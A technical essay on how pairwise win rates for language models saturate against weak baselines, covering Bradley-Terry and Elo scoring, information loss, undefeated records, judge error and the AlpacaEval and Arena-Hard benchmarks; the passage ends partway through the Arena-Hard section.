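# Saturated Win Rates and the Loss of Information in Pairwise Model Evaluation

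## What pairwise evaluation measures and how it saturates

Pairwise evaluation ranks language models by comparing their answers two at a time. A judge (a person or another language model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Evaluators repeat this over many prompts and report each model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced a scientific approach to paired comparison in 1927, and chess federations have long used a similar method to rate players. Pairwise evaluation suits chatbots because many requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no single correct answer.

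A win rate describes a model only in relation to its comparator, the model or answer it is judged against. If the comparator is much weaker, the model wins almost every time and the win rate is saturated, meaning that further improvement barely raises it. An evaluator who sees a win rate of 98% cannot tell whether the model is somewhat or vastly better than the comparator, how it would fare against another strong model, or whether it is worse in some respect than its previous version.

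### One prompt through the procedure

Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an older one by asking both to summarize how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs. The evaluator removes the models' names, labels the answers A and B in random order, and gives them to the judge with the request. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) uses a request of this kind. It instructs the judge to output A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie, and to disregard the length and order of the answers.

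The random order guards against a bias toward one position. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) ran comparisons in both orders with four judge models and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The largest shift was 25 points. Randomizing gives both models this advantage about equally often. A more careful evaluator runs every comparison in both orders and either drops a verdict that flips or counts it as a tie.

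A win rate is the average score over all prompts, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model with 600 wins, 60 ties and 90 losses over 750 prompts has a win rate of (600 + 30) / 750, or 84%. Some judges give more detail than this average keeps. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, collected verdicts on five levels, from a clear loss to a clear win, then collapsed them to three to compute win rates, so a narrow win and a clear win both counted as 1.

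### Why evaluators ask for comparisons

A judge can also mark each answer separately, say from 0 to 5, but this requires a shared standard, which a crowd of volunteers does not have. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes for their public website because they could not set a consistent grading rubric across so many users.

Model judges have a similar problem, and Anand measured its size. One judge may have a standing tendency to mark certain systems up, and no number of additional prompts will average that away. Reliability under a single judge therefore has a ceiling:

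ceiling = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

Here σ²(system) is the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems, and σ²(system × judge) is the variance that comes from judges disagreeing about which systems are good. A value of 1 would mean that one judge, given enough prompts, ranks systems as any other judge would. For marks from 0 to 5, Anand found ceilings between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of prompts with a panel of nine judges, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with the six current-generation judges alone. The ceiling for comparisons was 0.986, but that experiment covered only 11 systems and its interval runs from 0.934 to 1.000. The gain from using comparisons may therefore be modest over a well-designed set of marks, though it is large over a poorly designed one.

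Other evidence favors marks over comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that had lost a comparison and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, while marks reversed the preference in only 9%. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) also reports that marks tended to work better than comparisons, at lower cost, when researchers prompted models to score texts for qualities such as grandstanding. Comparing two answers side by side makes small differences visible, including those unrelated to quality. Comparisons are most attractive where a common standard is hard to write down, as it usually is for open-ended chat.

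### Three ways to choose the comparator

The design that needs the fewest judgments compares every model under test with the same fixed baseline, which some papers call an anchor. The automatic benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work this way. The number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of models, and adding a model requires only one new set of comparisons. Because the evaluator never compares two tested models directly, the ranking assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A would beat B. Model judges sometimes violate this assumption on individual prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept it as an approximation that holds well enough across a full benchmark.

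An evaluator can avoid the assumption by comparing every pair of models, but the number of judgments then grows with the square of the number of models. For 22 models and 750 prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 judgments from each judge for all pairs, compared with 16,500 for one fixed baseline.

The remaining design draws opponents from a pool that changes as models enter and leave. According to the *FAQ* of Arena, the public voting site that began as Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models, and the site draws new models after each vote. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models may appear more often than others.

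With a changing pool, a raw win rate partly reflects the schedule, since a model that meets weak opponents will look strong. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings by raw win rate with rankings by a statistical model of strength in two datasets. In a controlled tournament, where 11 models each played between 501 and 529 matches, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98). In data from Chatbot Arena, where the number of matches per model ranged from 954 to 30,416, the correlation was 0.91.

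### The Bradley-Terry formula and the Elo scale

The statistical model in question is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model i a strength score s_i and predicts the outcome of any match from two scores:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Predictions depend only on the gap between two models' scores. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning outside the group of models being compared. An evaluator estimates the scores by finding the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. Ties need separate treatment, and evaluators often count each one as half a win and half a loss.

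The formula lets evaluators predict the results of matches that never took place. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, the predicted odds of A beating C are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The prediction relies on the transitivity assumption, so it can fail if C is good at what A does badly.

Leaderboards usually print the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The scale replaces e with 10 and divides the gap by 400:

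P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A lead of 400 points thus means odds of 10 to 1. Chess federations update a player's rating after each game or tournament, which gives recent games more influence. Chatbot Arena began with similar running updates, then switched in 2023 to fitting all votes at once, while keeping the same rating scale. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update explains that most models stay the same from one vote to the next, so the order of the votes should not matter.

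| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |
| 800 | 99% |

LMSYS once listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 points and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo at 1112. This 105-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 65% for GPT-4-Turbo, so a model with a seemingly decisive leaderboard lead can still lose about one comparison in three.

### Saturation

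A win rate is saturated when it is so close to 0% or 100% that real differences between models barely change it. In the table, the first 100 points of lead raise the expected win rate by 14 percentage points, but the 200 points between 600 and 800 raise it by only 2. The curve flattens gradually, so saturation has no sharp threshold.

Suppose that model X leads an old baseline by 600 points and model Y leads it by 800. Their expected win rates are 97% and 99%, so over 750 prompts Y will win only about 15 more comparisons than X. An unlucky sample of prompts or a slightly erratic judge could hide that difference, even though Y is 200 points stronger than X and should beat it in 76% of direct comparisons. If the same models were compared on the same prompts with a baseline 100 points stronger than X and 100 points weaker than Y, their expected win rates would be 36% for X and 64% for Y.

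Real benchmarks show the same crowding at the low end of the scale. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who call this "signal saturation", used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for the others. The strongest, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Because all the rivals lost on those prompts, about two thirds of the comparisons with o3 did not help rank them.

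Fitting Bradley-Terry scores does not necessarily correct for lopsided data. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Daynauth and colleagues analyzed, GPT-4-Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Bradley-Terry overestimated its strength and predicted its held-out matches less well than Elo ratings updated after each match, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.82 against 0.95. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the error to the imbalance between wins and losses, but a win rate of about 76% is far from saturation, and the uneven schedule of matches may explain part of the error.

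### Near-indifference

A win rate can also fail to rank models because the judge finds their answers about equally good. This near-indifference keeps the win rate close to 50%, since the judge has little to base a verdict on even after reading both answers. It differs from saturation, where an evaluator could predict nearly every verdict before the judge reads anything.

*The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) uses a simple model of the judge in which the verdict depends on the quality gap between the two answers, a bonus for the position the judge favors, and random noise. The bonus cannot overturn a large gap, but as the gap approaches zero, the bonus and the noise determine the verdict, and swapping the order of the answers is most likely to flip it. Where one side won 69% to 75% of comparisons, about 12% of verdicts flipped, and the rate rose as the two sides became more evenly matched. *When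 LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judges that compared passages for relevance to a search query. Depending on the model, swapping the order changed roughly 24% to 45% of verdicts, and the share grew as the passages became harder to tell apart.

Judges do not always declare a tie when two answers are equally good. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. Judges that marked each answer separately gave identical marks in 85% to 93% of cases, but the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. In other evaluations, the wording of the judge prompt may contribute to this. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, rules out ties unless the answers are truly indistinguishable. When a judge has to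 choose between equal answers, a preference for confident phrasing can produce an apparent lead.

Human voters declare ties more freely, but a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of arena votes in which 30% to 40% of comparisons ended in a draw. Draws were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models can arrive at the same correct answer. The gap between the models' ratings made almost no difference. Many ties therefore seem to come from the prompts. For example, two very unequal models can both name the capital of France, so the resulting tie gives no information about the gap between them.

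A win rate of 50% can also occur when the judge has a clear preference on every prompt, so it doesn't establish near-indifference. For example, one model may be better at code and the other at prose, and each may win half the prompts. Breaking the results down by type of prompt will usually show this.

Saturated win rates and near-indifference have different causes, so they require different remedies. A saturated win rate requires a comparator closer in strength to the models under test. Near-indifference requires harder prompts, a more discerning judge or more data, and the amount of data can be large. *The Resolution Blind Spot* calculates that an evaluator needs 2,737 prompts, each judged in both orders, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point edge over parity. Some pairs of models have both problems. Two models may each beat an old baseline 98% of the time and also leave the judge undecided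 when compared directly, in which case replacing the baseline will not separate them.

### Benchmarks with correct answers

Evaluators also call ordinary benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions, "saturated" when leading models answer nearly everything correctly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study showed signs of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when scores bunch together well below that ceiling. Stagnation resembles near-indifference because in both cases the evaluation fails to separate models that still have room to improve.

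Pairwise comparison can still distinguish models with perfect scores, because they can differ visibly in how they reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by showing judges only transcripts of correctly solved problems, so they could not separate models by correctness. The judges compared newer models' transcripts with those of older models whose ability was already known. These comparisons predicted how well 16 newer models would do on harder problems, with about one fifth of the error that came from assigning every model the older models' average. Scores for single transcripts did not reliably improve on that average. However, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

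The reverse also happens, and it matters more for interpreting a high win rate. A model that completes 40% of a set of difficult proofs and makes sensible partial progress on the rest will have a win rate near 100% against an older model that produces nonsense, even though the newer model fails most of the problems. Against a model that also completes 40% of the proofs, the same answers might have a win rate of about 50%. Chatbot Arena lets voters mark both answers as bad, but a win rate alone does not record those votes.

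## How much a one-sided comparison can tell

A comparison is most useful when its outcome is hardest to predict. Two standard quantities measure how quickly it becomes less useful as one side wins more often. Entropy limits how much information a verdict can carry, and Fisher information determines how precisely a set of verdicts can estimate a model's score.

### Entropy

If a model wins with probability p, and there are no ties, the entropy of one verdict in bits is

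H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss carries one bit of information. A verdict has an entropy of 1 bit at a win rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, 0.14 at 98% and 0.08 at 99%. At 98%, a loss carries 5.6 bits because it is unexpected, but only one comparison in 50 is a loss, and each of the other 49 carries about 0.03 bits. Five hundred verdicts at 98% can therefore hold no more information than 71 verdicts at 50%.

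The actual yield is lower, because some of the unpredictability is noise. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, subtract the noise explicitly:

information = H(verdict) − average H(verdict, if the true strengths were known)

Suppose an evaluator knows that a new model leads the old baseline by either 600 or 800 Elo points and considers both equally likely. The next verdict against that baseline has an entropy of 0.143 bits, but 0.139 bits would remain even if the evaluator knew the true lead, so the comparison yields only 0.004 bits about which lead is correct. Against a baseline rated 700 points above the old one, halfway between the new model's two possible ratings, the entropy is 1 bit, and 0.943 bits would remain. That comparison yields 0.057 bits, about 14 times as much.

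The subtraction also accounts for judges who are nearly indifferent. If a judge tosses a coin, its verdicts have the full 1 bit of entropy but carry no information about the models. An even win rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a comparison is informative, which matters when evaluators use this formula to choose pairs.

### Fisher information

Let d be the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores, so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A small change in d moves the win rate by p(1 − p) times that change. The variance of a single verdict, scored 1 or 0, is also p(1 − p). Fisher information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

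I(d) = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

Verdicts at a 98% win rate are less noisy than verdicts at 50%, but the slope shrinks by the same factor and is squared in the formula, so the evaluator still loses information. The same quantity is the weight of one observation in logistic regression, the family of models that includes Bradley-Terry (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018, *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*).

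With n independent comparisons, the standard error of the gap is 1 / √(n p(1 − p)). Multiplying by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, converts it to Elo points.

| Win rate | Lead in Elo points | Entropy (bits) | Fisher information | Standard error with 500 comparisons (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 16 |
| 75% | 191 | 0.81 | 0.188 | 18 |
| 90% | 382 | 0.47 | 0.090 | 26 |
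| 95% | 512 | 0.29 | 0.048 | 36 |
| 98% | 676 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 55 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 78 |

Each comparison gives slightly less information about the rating gap as the win rate rises from 50% to about 75%, and much less beyond 90%. With 500 comparisons at a 98% win rate, an evaluator can estimate the stronger model's lead only to within about 109 Elo points either way at 95% confidence, compared with 30 points at an even win rate. The evaluator would need about 6,400 comparisons at 98% to match the precision of 500 at 50%.

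Fisher information also falls faster than entropy. At a 98% win rate, Fisher information is at 8% of its maximum, while entropy is still at 14%. An evaluator who looks only at entropy will underestimate how much information is lost.

### A regression behind a 98% win rate

Suppose a model beats its baseline 98% of the time, or odds of 49 to 1, which is 3.89 on the log-odds scale. A new version is 0.5 lower on that scale, equivalent to 87 Elo points. Its odds against the baseline fall to about 30 to 1, and its win rate falls to 96.7%. Over 500 prompts, the expected number of losses rises from 10 to 16. In direct comparisons with the old version, the new one would win 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, of the time.

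The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each version answers its own independent sample of prompts, the usual approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.98 and p₂ is 0.967, which gives about 2,500 prompts per version, or 5,000 judgments in all. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, uses a similar approximation for its power calculations. In a head-to-head comparison, the evaluator needs to distinguish 38% from 50%, which takes about 130 judgments.

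Saturation accounts for only part of this 40-fold difference. If the baseline were exactly as strong as the old version, the two win rates would be 50% and 38%, and the evaluator would need about 250 prompts per version. Replacing the saturated baseline therefore cuts the total number of comparisons by a factor of 10. Comparing the versions directly cuts it by another factor of 4, because the evaluator estimates one win rate instead of the difference between two.

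The figure of 130 depends on the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the regression as a slight decline across all prompts, but a regression can also be narrow. Suppose the new version fails outright on 1.3% of all prompts, each of which the old version used to win, and is unchanged on the rest. Its win rate against the baseline again falls to 96.7%, but it would still win about 49.4% of head-to-head comparisons with the old version. If the judge chooses at random between equally good answers, detecting the difference from 50% would take roughly 50,000 direct comparisons. The old baseline would be the better comparator here, despite its saturation, because direct comparison can be very inefficient for rare failures even though it is efficient for broad declines.

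### Reusing the same prompts

Most evaluators give both versions the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others for both versions, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and this shared variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the effect for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was close to the variance of one model's score alone, or about half what independent samples would give. If the same holds for win rates, the evaluator in the example needs about 1,300 prompts instead of 2,500. This is an extrapolation, because those benchmarks generally mark answers as correct or incorrect without a comparator.

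Even in the best case for pairing, where the new version loses every comparison that the old one lost plus a further 1.3% of all comparisons, the evaluator needs about 620 prompts to collect the eight or so changed verdicts that the test requires. Judging both versions on these prompts takes about 1,240 judgments, more than nine times as many as the head-to-head test needs for a broad decline.

The only evidence in such a test comes from informative comparisons, which are prompts where the two versions get different verdicts against the same baseline. If the two versions' results on a given prompt are independent, only about 5% of prompts are informative in this example. That leaves about 130 informative comparisons among the 2,500 prompts, and the new version wins 38% of them. This matches the size and result of the head-to-head test but takes 40 times the resources. Don-Yehiya and colleagues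 measured the share of informative comparisons for real baselines and found it much higher, because their models are closer in strength.

The evaluator can reduce the noise further by having each version answer every prompt several times and averaging the results. Wang found that the variation between one model's answers to the same question usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their results as independent. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

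The averaged design needs its own sample-size calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for paired questions that includes the number of answers drawn from each model. When computing error bars, the evaluator must also treat all answers to one prompt as a group, because ten answers to each of 50 prompts are not 500 independent results. *evalci* therefore resamples whole groups instead of single answers.

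A search for regressions usually covers several categories of prompt, which further increases the number of prompts needed. Holm's procedure, one of two corrections that *evalci* offers, limits false alarms by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. With ten categories, the strictest threshold is 0.5% instead of 5%. Detecting the example regression at that threshold would take about 4,300 independent prompts per version in the affected category.

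### A model that never loses

Suppose a model wins all 500 of its comparisons with the baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this record is 0.7% if the model's true lead is 800 Elo points, 61% if it is 1,200 and 95% if it is 1,600. The probability keeps rising with the lead and never reaches a maximum, so no finite score fits the data best. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes a fitting algorithm that assigns an undefeated player infinite strength after one step.

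Statisticians call this separation, and ordinary software may not report it. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The software gave the 76ers a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Both numbers were artifacts of where the algorithm stopped. Taken at face value, they imply no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

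Finite estimates exist if and only if the competitors cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. L. R. Ford established this condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) state it in this form in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition using a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once. Finite and unique estimates exist if and only if a path of arrows leads from every competitor to every other.

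One unbeaten model violates the condition, but a set of models that all have losses can violate it too. Suppose three new models sometimes beat one another, three old models do the same, and the new models win every comparison against the old ones. The score differences within each group are then finite, but the gap between the groups is infinite.

If two models each beat a fixed baseline every time and are never compared with each other, the data do not determine which is stronger. Butler and Whelan call the predicted probability of one beating the other "arbitrary", because every value from 0 to 1 fits the results equally well.

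An evaluator can check Ford's condition only after collecting the verdicts. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) therefore looks for conditions under which the data will probably satisfy it. Earlier results require enough comparisons and a limited range of strengths, but saturation means the range is wide. Small test sets are especially at risk of violating Ford's condition. A model with a true win rate of 98% has a 36% chance of winning all 50 comparisons in a set.

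Estimates are also unstable when a record is nearly perfect. A model with 499 wins and 1 loss has an estimated lead of 1,079 points, but if one of those wins were a loss, the estimate would fall to 958. At 250 wins and 250 losses, one changed verdict moves the estimate by only 1.4 points. A single judge error or badly formatted answer can shift the estimate for a nearly perfect record by more than most differences of interest.

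The usual error bars also fail. The standard formula estimates the variance of a verdict as p(1 − p), which is zero when the observed win rate is 100%. Resampling the verdicts gives the same answer, because a record without losses has no losses to draw. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows both kinds of error bar collapsing to zero width on a math contest with 15 problems. After 500 straight wins, an evaluator can still say with 95% confidence that the true win rate is above 99.4%. That corresponds to a lead of at least about 890 Elo points, though the data put no upper limit on the lead.

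### Priors and penalties

Leaderboards need finite scores, so evaluators often add a prior, an assumption about plausible strengths before seeing any data. In the simplest case, with one model and one baseline, a common family of priors has the same effect as adding a imaginary wins and a imaginary losses to the record. The most probable score then satisfies

odds of winning = (wins + a) / (losses + a)

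Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, discusses three members of this family. Setting a to 0 makes every score equally likely in advance and leaves the infinite estimate in place. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics, sets a to 1/2. Setting a to 1 makes every win probability equally likely. The formula gives these leads in Elo points:

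| Wins–losses | a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 490–10 | 676 | 668 | 660 |
| 50–0 | infinite | 802 | 683 |
| 500–0 | infinite | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| 5,000–0 | infinite | 1,600 | 1,480 |

At 490 wins and 10 losses, the choice of prior hardly matters. For a perfect record of 500 wins, the two finite estimates differ by 120 points, and both rise by about 400 points with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. More wins do justify a higher lower bound on the model's strength, but a reader who sees a lead of 1,080 points cannot tell that it reflects the size of the test set and the choice of prior.

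Newman extends the idea to a full tournament by giving each player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average player. These games create the missing paths between players, so a finite solution always exists.

Evaluators can get a similar result by adding a penalty for extreme scores to the fitting procedure. Arena describes a version of its Bradley-Terry score that does this to prevent overfitting and ensure a unique solution when data are scarce. A parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty applies to the absolute size of the scores, a model with 500 straight wins over one baseline gets a lead of 1,480 points at λ = 0.1, 1,080 at λ = 1 and 676 at λ = 10. Without a penalty, a model that wins 98% of the time gets the same 676-point lead.

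A penalty is still better than an infinite score or a meaningless number from the software. Kosmidis and Firth prove that a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior always produces finite estimates and pulls the predicted win probabilities toward 50%. But they also point out that, for a given set of comparisons, the penalized estimate can take only finitely many values, so the usual confidence intervals must miss the true gap when it is large enough, whatever their stated confidence level.

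### Judge error

The calculations above assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it reverses a share e of its verdicts, regardless of which answer deserved to win. The observed win rate becomes

observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that allows for different error rates in the two directions. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this formula applies to win rates as well as to marks of correct or incorrect.

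If the judge picks the wrong winner in 5% of comparisons, even a perfect model cannot have an observed win rate above 95%. A model with a true win rate of 98% has an observed rate of 93.2%, so its measured lead is 455 Elo points instead of 676. About 72% of its recorded losses are wins that the judge reversed.

The false losses also add noise. The Fisher information is now

I(d) = [(1 − 2e) p(1 − p)]² / [observed rate × (1 − observed rate)]

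At a true win rate of 98%, the information per comparison is 0.0049, a quarter of its value under a perfect judge, and the standard error with 500 comparisons doubles from 55 to 111 points. At a win rate of 50%, the same judge reduces the information by only 19%. In the regression example, the requirement rises from 2,500 to about 8,400 independent prompts per version when each version is compared with the baseline, but only from 130 to 160 when the versions are compared head-to-head.

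A constant error rate is a simplification, because judges tend to be less consistent on close calls and may make fewer errors when one answer is much better. Errors also cap the win rate an evaluator can observe, so a reliably measured win rate of 98% implies that e is at most 2%. But even small error rates matter near the top of the scale. At a true win rate of 98%, an error rate of 1% removes about a third of the information.

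If the evaluator knows e, reversing the formula recovers the true win rate:

p = (observed win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

Estimating e requires comparisons that people have also judged, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the result. Lee and colleagues tested the general form of this correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as calibration data. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the average width of the 95% intervals ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points, compared with the 1.3 points by which the regression in the example moves the win rate.

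Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected model judge gives a more precise estimate than the same human labels used directly. By their formula, a judge with a 5% error rate in both directions is more precise only if the true win rate lies between about 6% and 94%, even with unlimited free judgments. At a true win rate of 98%, the judge's error rate would have to be below about 1.9%. An evaluator with a limited budget for human labels may therefore do better to have people judge one-sided comparisons directly.

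When two versions are compared, the judge's error rate may also differ between them. If it rose from 5% to 6.2% because the new version writes in a less familiar style, the observed win rate would fall as much as in the example regression, even with no change in quality.

Fiedler shows how a correction can fail in this situation, using judges that marked exam answers as correct or incorrect. With Mistral Large as the judge, judge quality on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Applying a single correction to both models could reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them while the interval still suggested confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring judge quality separately for each model before relying on a shared correction, so correcting a comparison between two versions requires human labels for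 both.

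## Automatic benchmarks with one fixed baseline

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each use one fixed baseline, so developers can compare a new model's score with scores from earlier months. But as models improve, the win rates of the strongest ones approach saturation. Both benchmarks have replaced their original baselines.

### AlpacaEval and text-davinci-003

AlpacaEval, released in 2023, has 805 prompts. The original version used GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. To check GPT-4's judgments, the maintainers collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 prompts. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, and a single human annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time.

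GPT-4 itself won 95.3% of its comparisons, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude won 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. The open model Guanaco-65B won 71.8%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4's standard error is smaller than Guanaco's in percentage points but larger in Elo points, at about 27 compared with 14. Later models could improve on GPT-4's win rate by at most 4.7 percentage points.

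The maintainers warn against using AlpacaEval for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, partly because the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause.

### Xwin-LM and GPT-4

In September 2023 the Xwin-LM project released a 70-billion-parameter model that took first place on AlpacaEval. The model's page, *Xwin LM 70B V0.1*, lists its win rate against text-davinci-003 as 95.57% and GPT-4's as 95.28%. Over 805 prompts, that is a difference of about two comparisons. The page also reports that Xwin-LM-70B won 60.61% of the time when compared directly with GPT-4.

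The two baseline scores alone would not have led anyone to expect this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of Xwin-LM-70B beating GPT-4 are the ratio of their odds against the baseline:

predicted odds = (95.57 / 4.43) / (95.28 / 4.72) = 21.6 / 20.2 = 1.07

This corresponds to a win rate of 51.7%, or a lead of 12 Elo points, compared with a lead of 75 points from the direct result.

Sampling error could explain the whole discrepancy. If the two models' results against the baseline are independent, their scores are compatible at 95% confidence with any direct win rate between about 40% and 63%. That range includes 50%, so the baseline scores could not show which model was better. The same number of direct comparisons narrows the range to between 57% and 64%.

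Other models in the same table depart from their predictions by more than sampling error can explain:

| Model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Predicted win rate against GPT-4 | Reported win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM-70B | 95.6% | 51.7% | 60.6% |
| WizardLM-70B | 92.9% | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 92.7% | 38.5% | 51.2% |
| Xwin-LM-13B | 91.8% | 35.6% | 55.3% |
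| ChatGPT | 89.4% | 29.4% | 16.6% |
| WizardLM-13B | 89.2% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| Xwin-LM-7B | 87.4% | 25.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 81.1% | 17.5% | 30.9% |

ChatGPT ranks above Xwin-LM-7B when both are scored against text-davinci-003. But Xwin-LM-7B won almost three times as often against GPT-4 as ChatGPT did, and it won 76.4% of their direct comparisons. More prompts would not have corrected this ranking, because scores against text-davinci-003 apparently measured something different from what decided these closer comparisons.

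Answer length may be part of the explanation. AlpacaEval reports that when the lengths clearly differed, its GPT-4 judge preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and human annotators 64%. A preference for length or detail is more likely to decide the verdict when both answers are good than when the baseline is weak, because most modern models beat a weak baseline on quality whatever their style. This is a conjecture, since the Xwin-LM page does not report answer lengths.

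Developers began quoting results against a stronger comparator before the benchmark changed. In October 2023, Xwin-LM (2023) highlighted win rates against GPT-4 for the next versions of its smaller models, with 59.83% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 70.36% for the 13-billion.

### The move to GPT-4 Turbo

AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the new baseline and the new judge. The maintainers' release note describes the new judge as better and cheaper. The judge's preferences also became continuous, so a verdict could show how confident the judge was.

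The stronger baseline again left room for the best models to score higher. In a later comparison of 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each won half of their comparisons with each other. At a 50% win rate, 805 comparisons are enough to estimate a model's lead to within about 24 Elo points at 95% confidence, compared with about 57 at GPT-4's old win rate.

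GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so if it favors its own answers, every tested model's win rate will be too low. The ranking would not change if this bias affected all models equally, but it might lower the win rate less for a model that writes like GPT-4 Turbo.

The maintainers later added an adjustment for answer length, which raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. They kept the original leaderboard available because scores against GPT-4 Turbo cannot be compared with scores against text-davinci-003. Any benchmark that replaces its baseline has to start a new series of scores or rerun the older models.

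### Arena-Hard and separability

Arena-Hard tries to distinguish models better by using harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) grouped 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and sampled two from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500.

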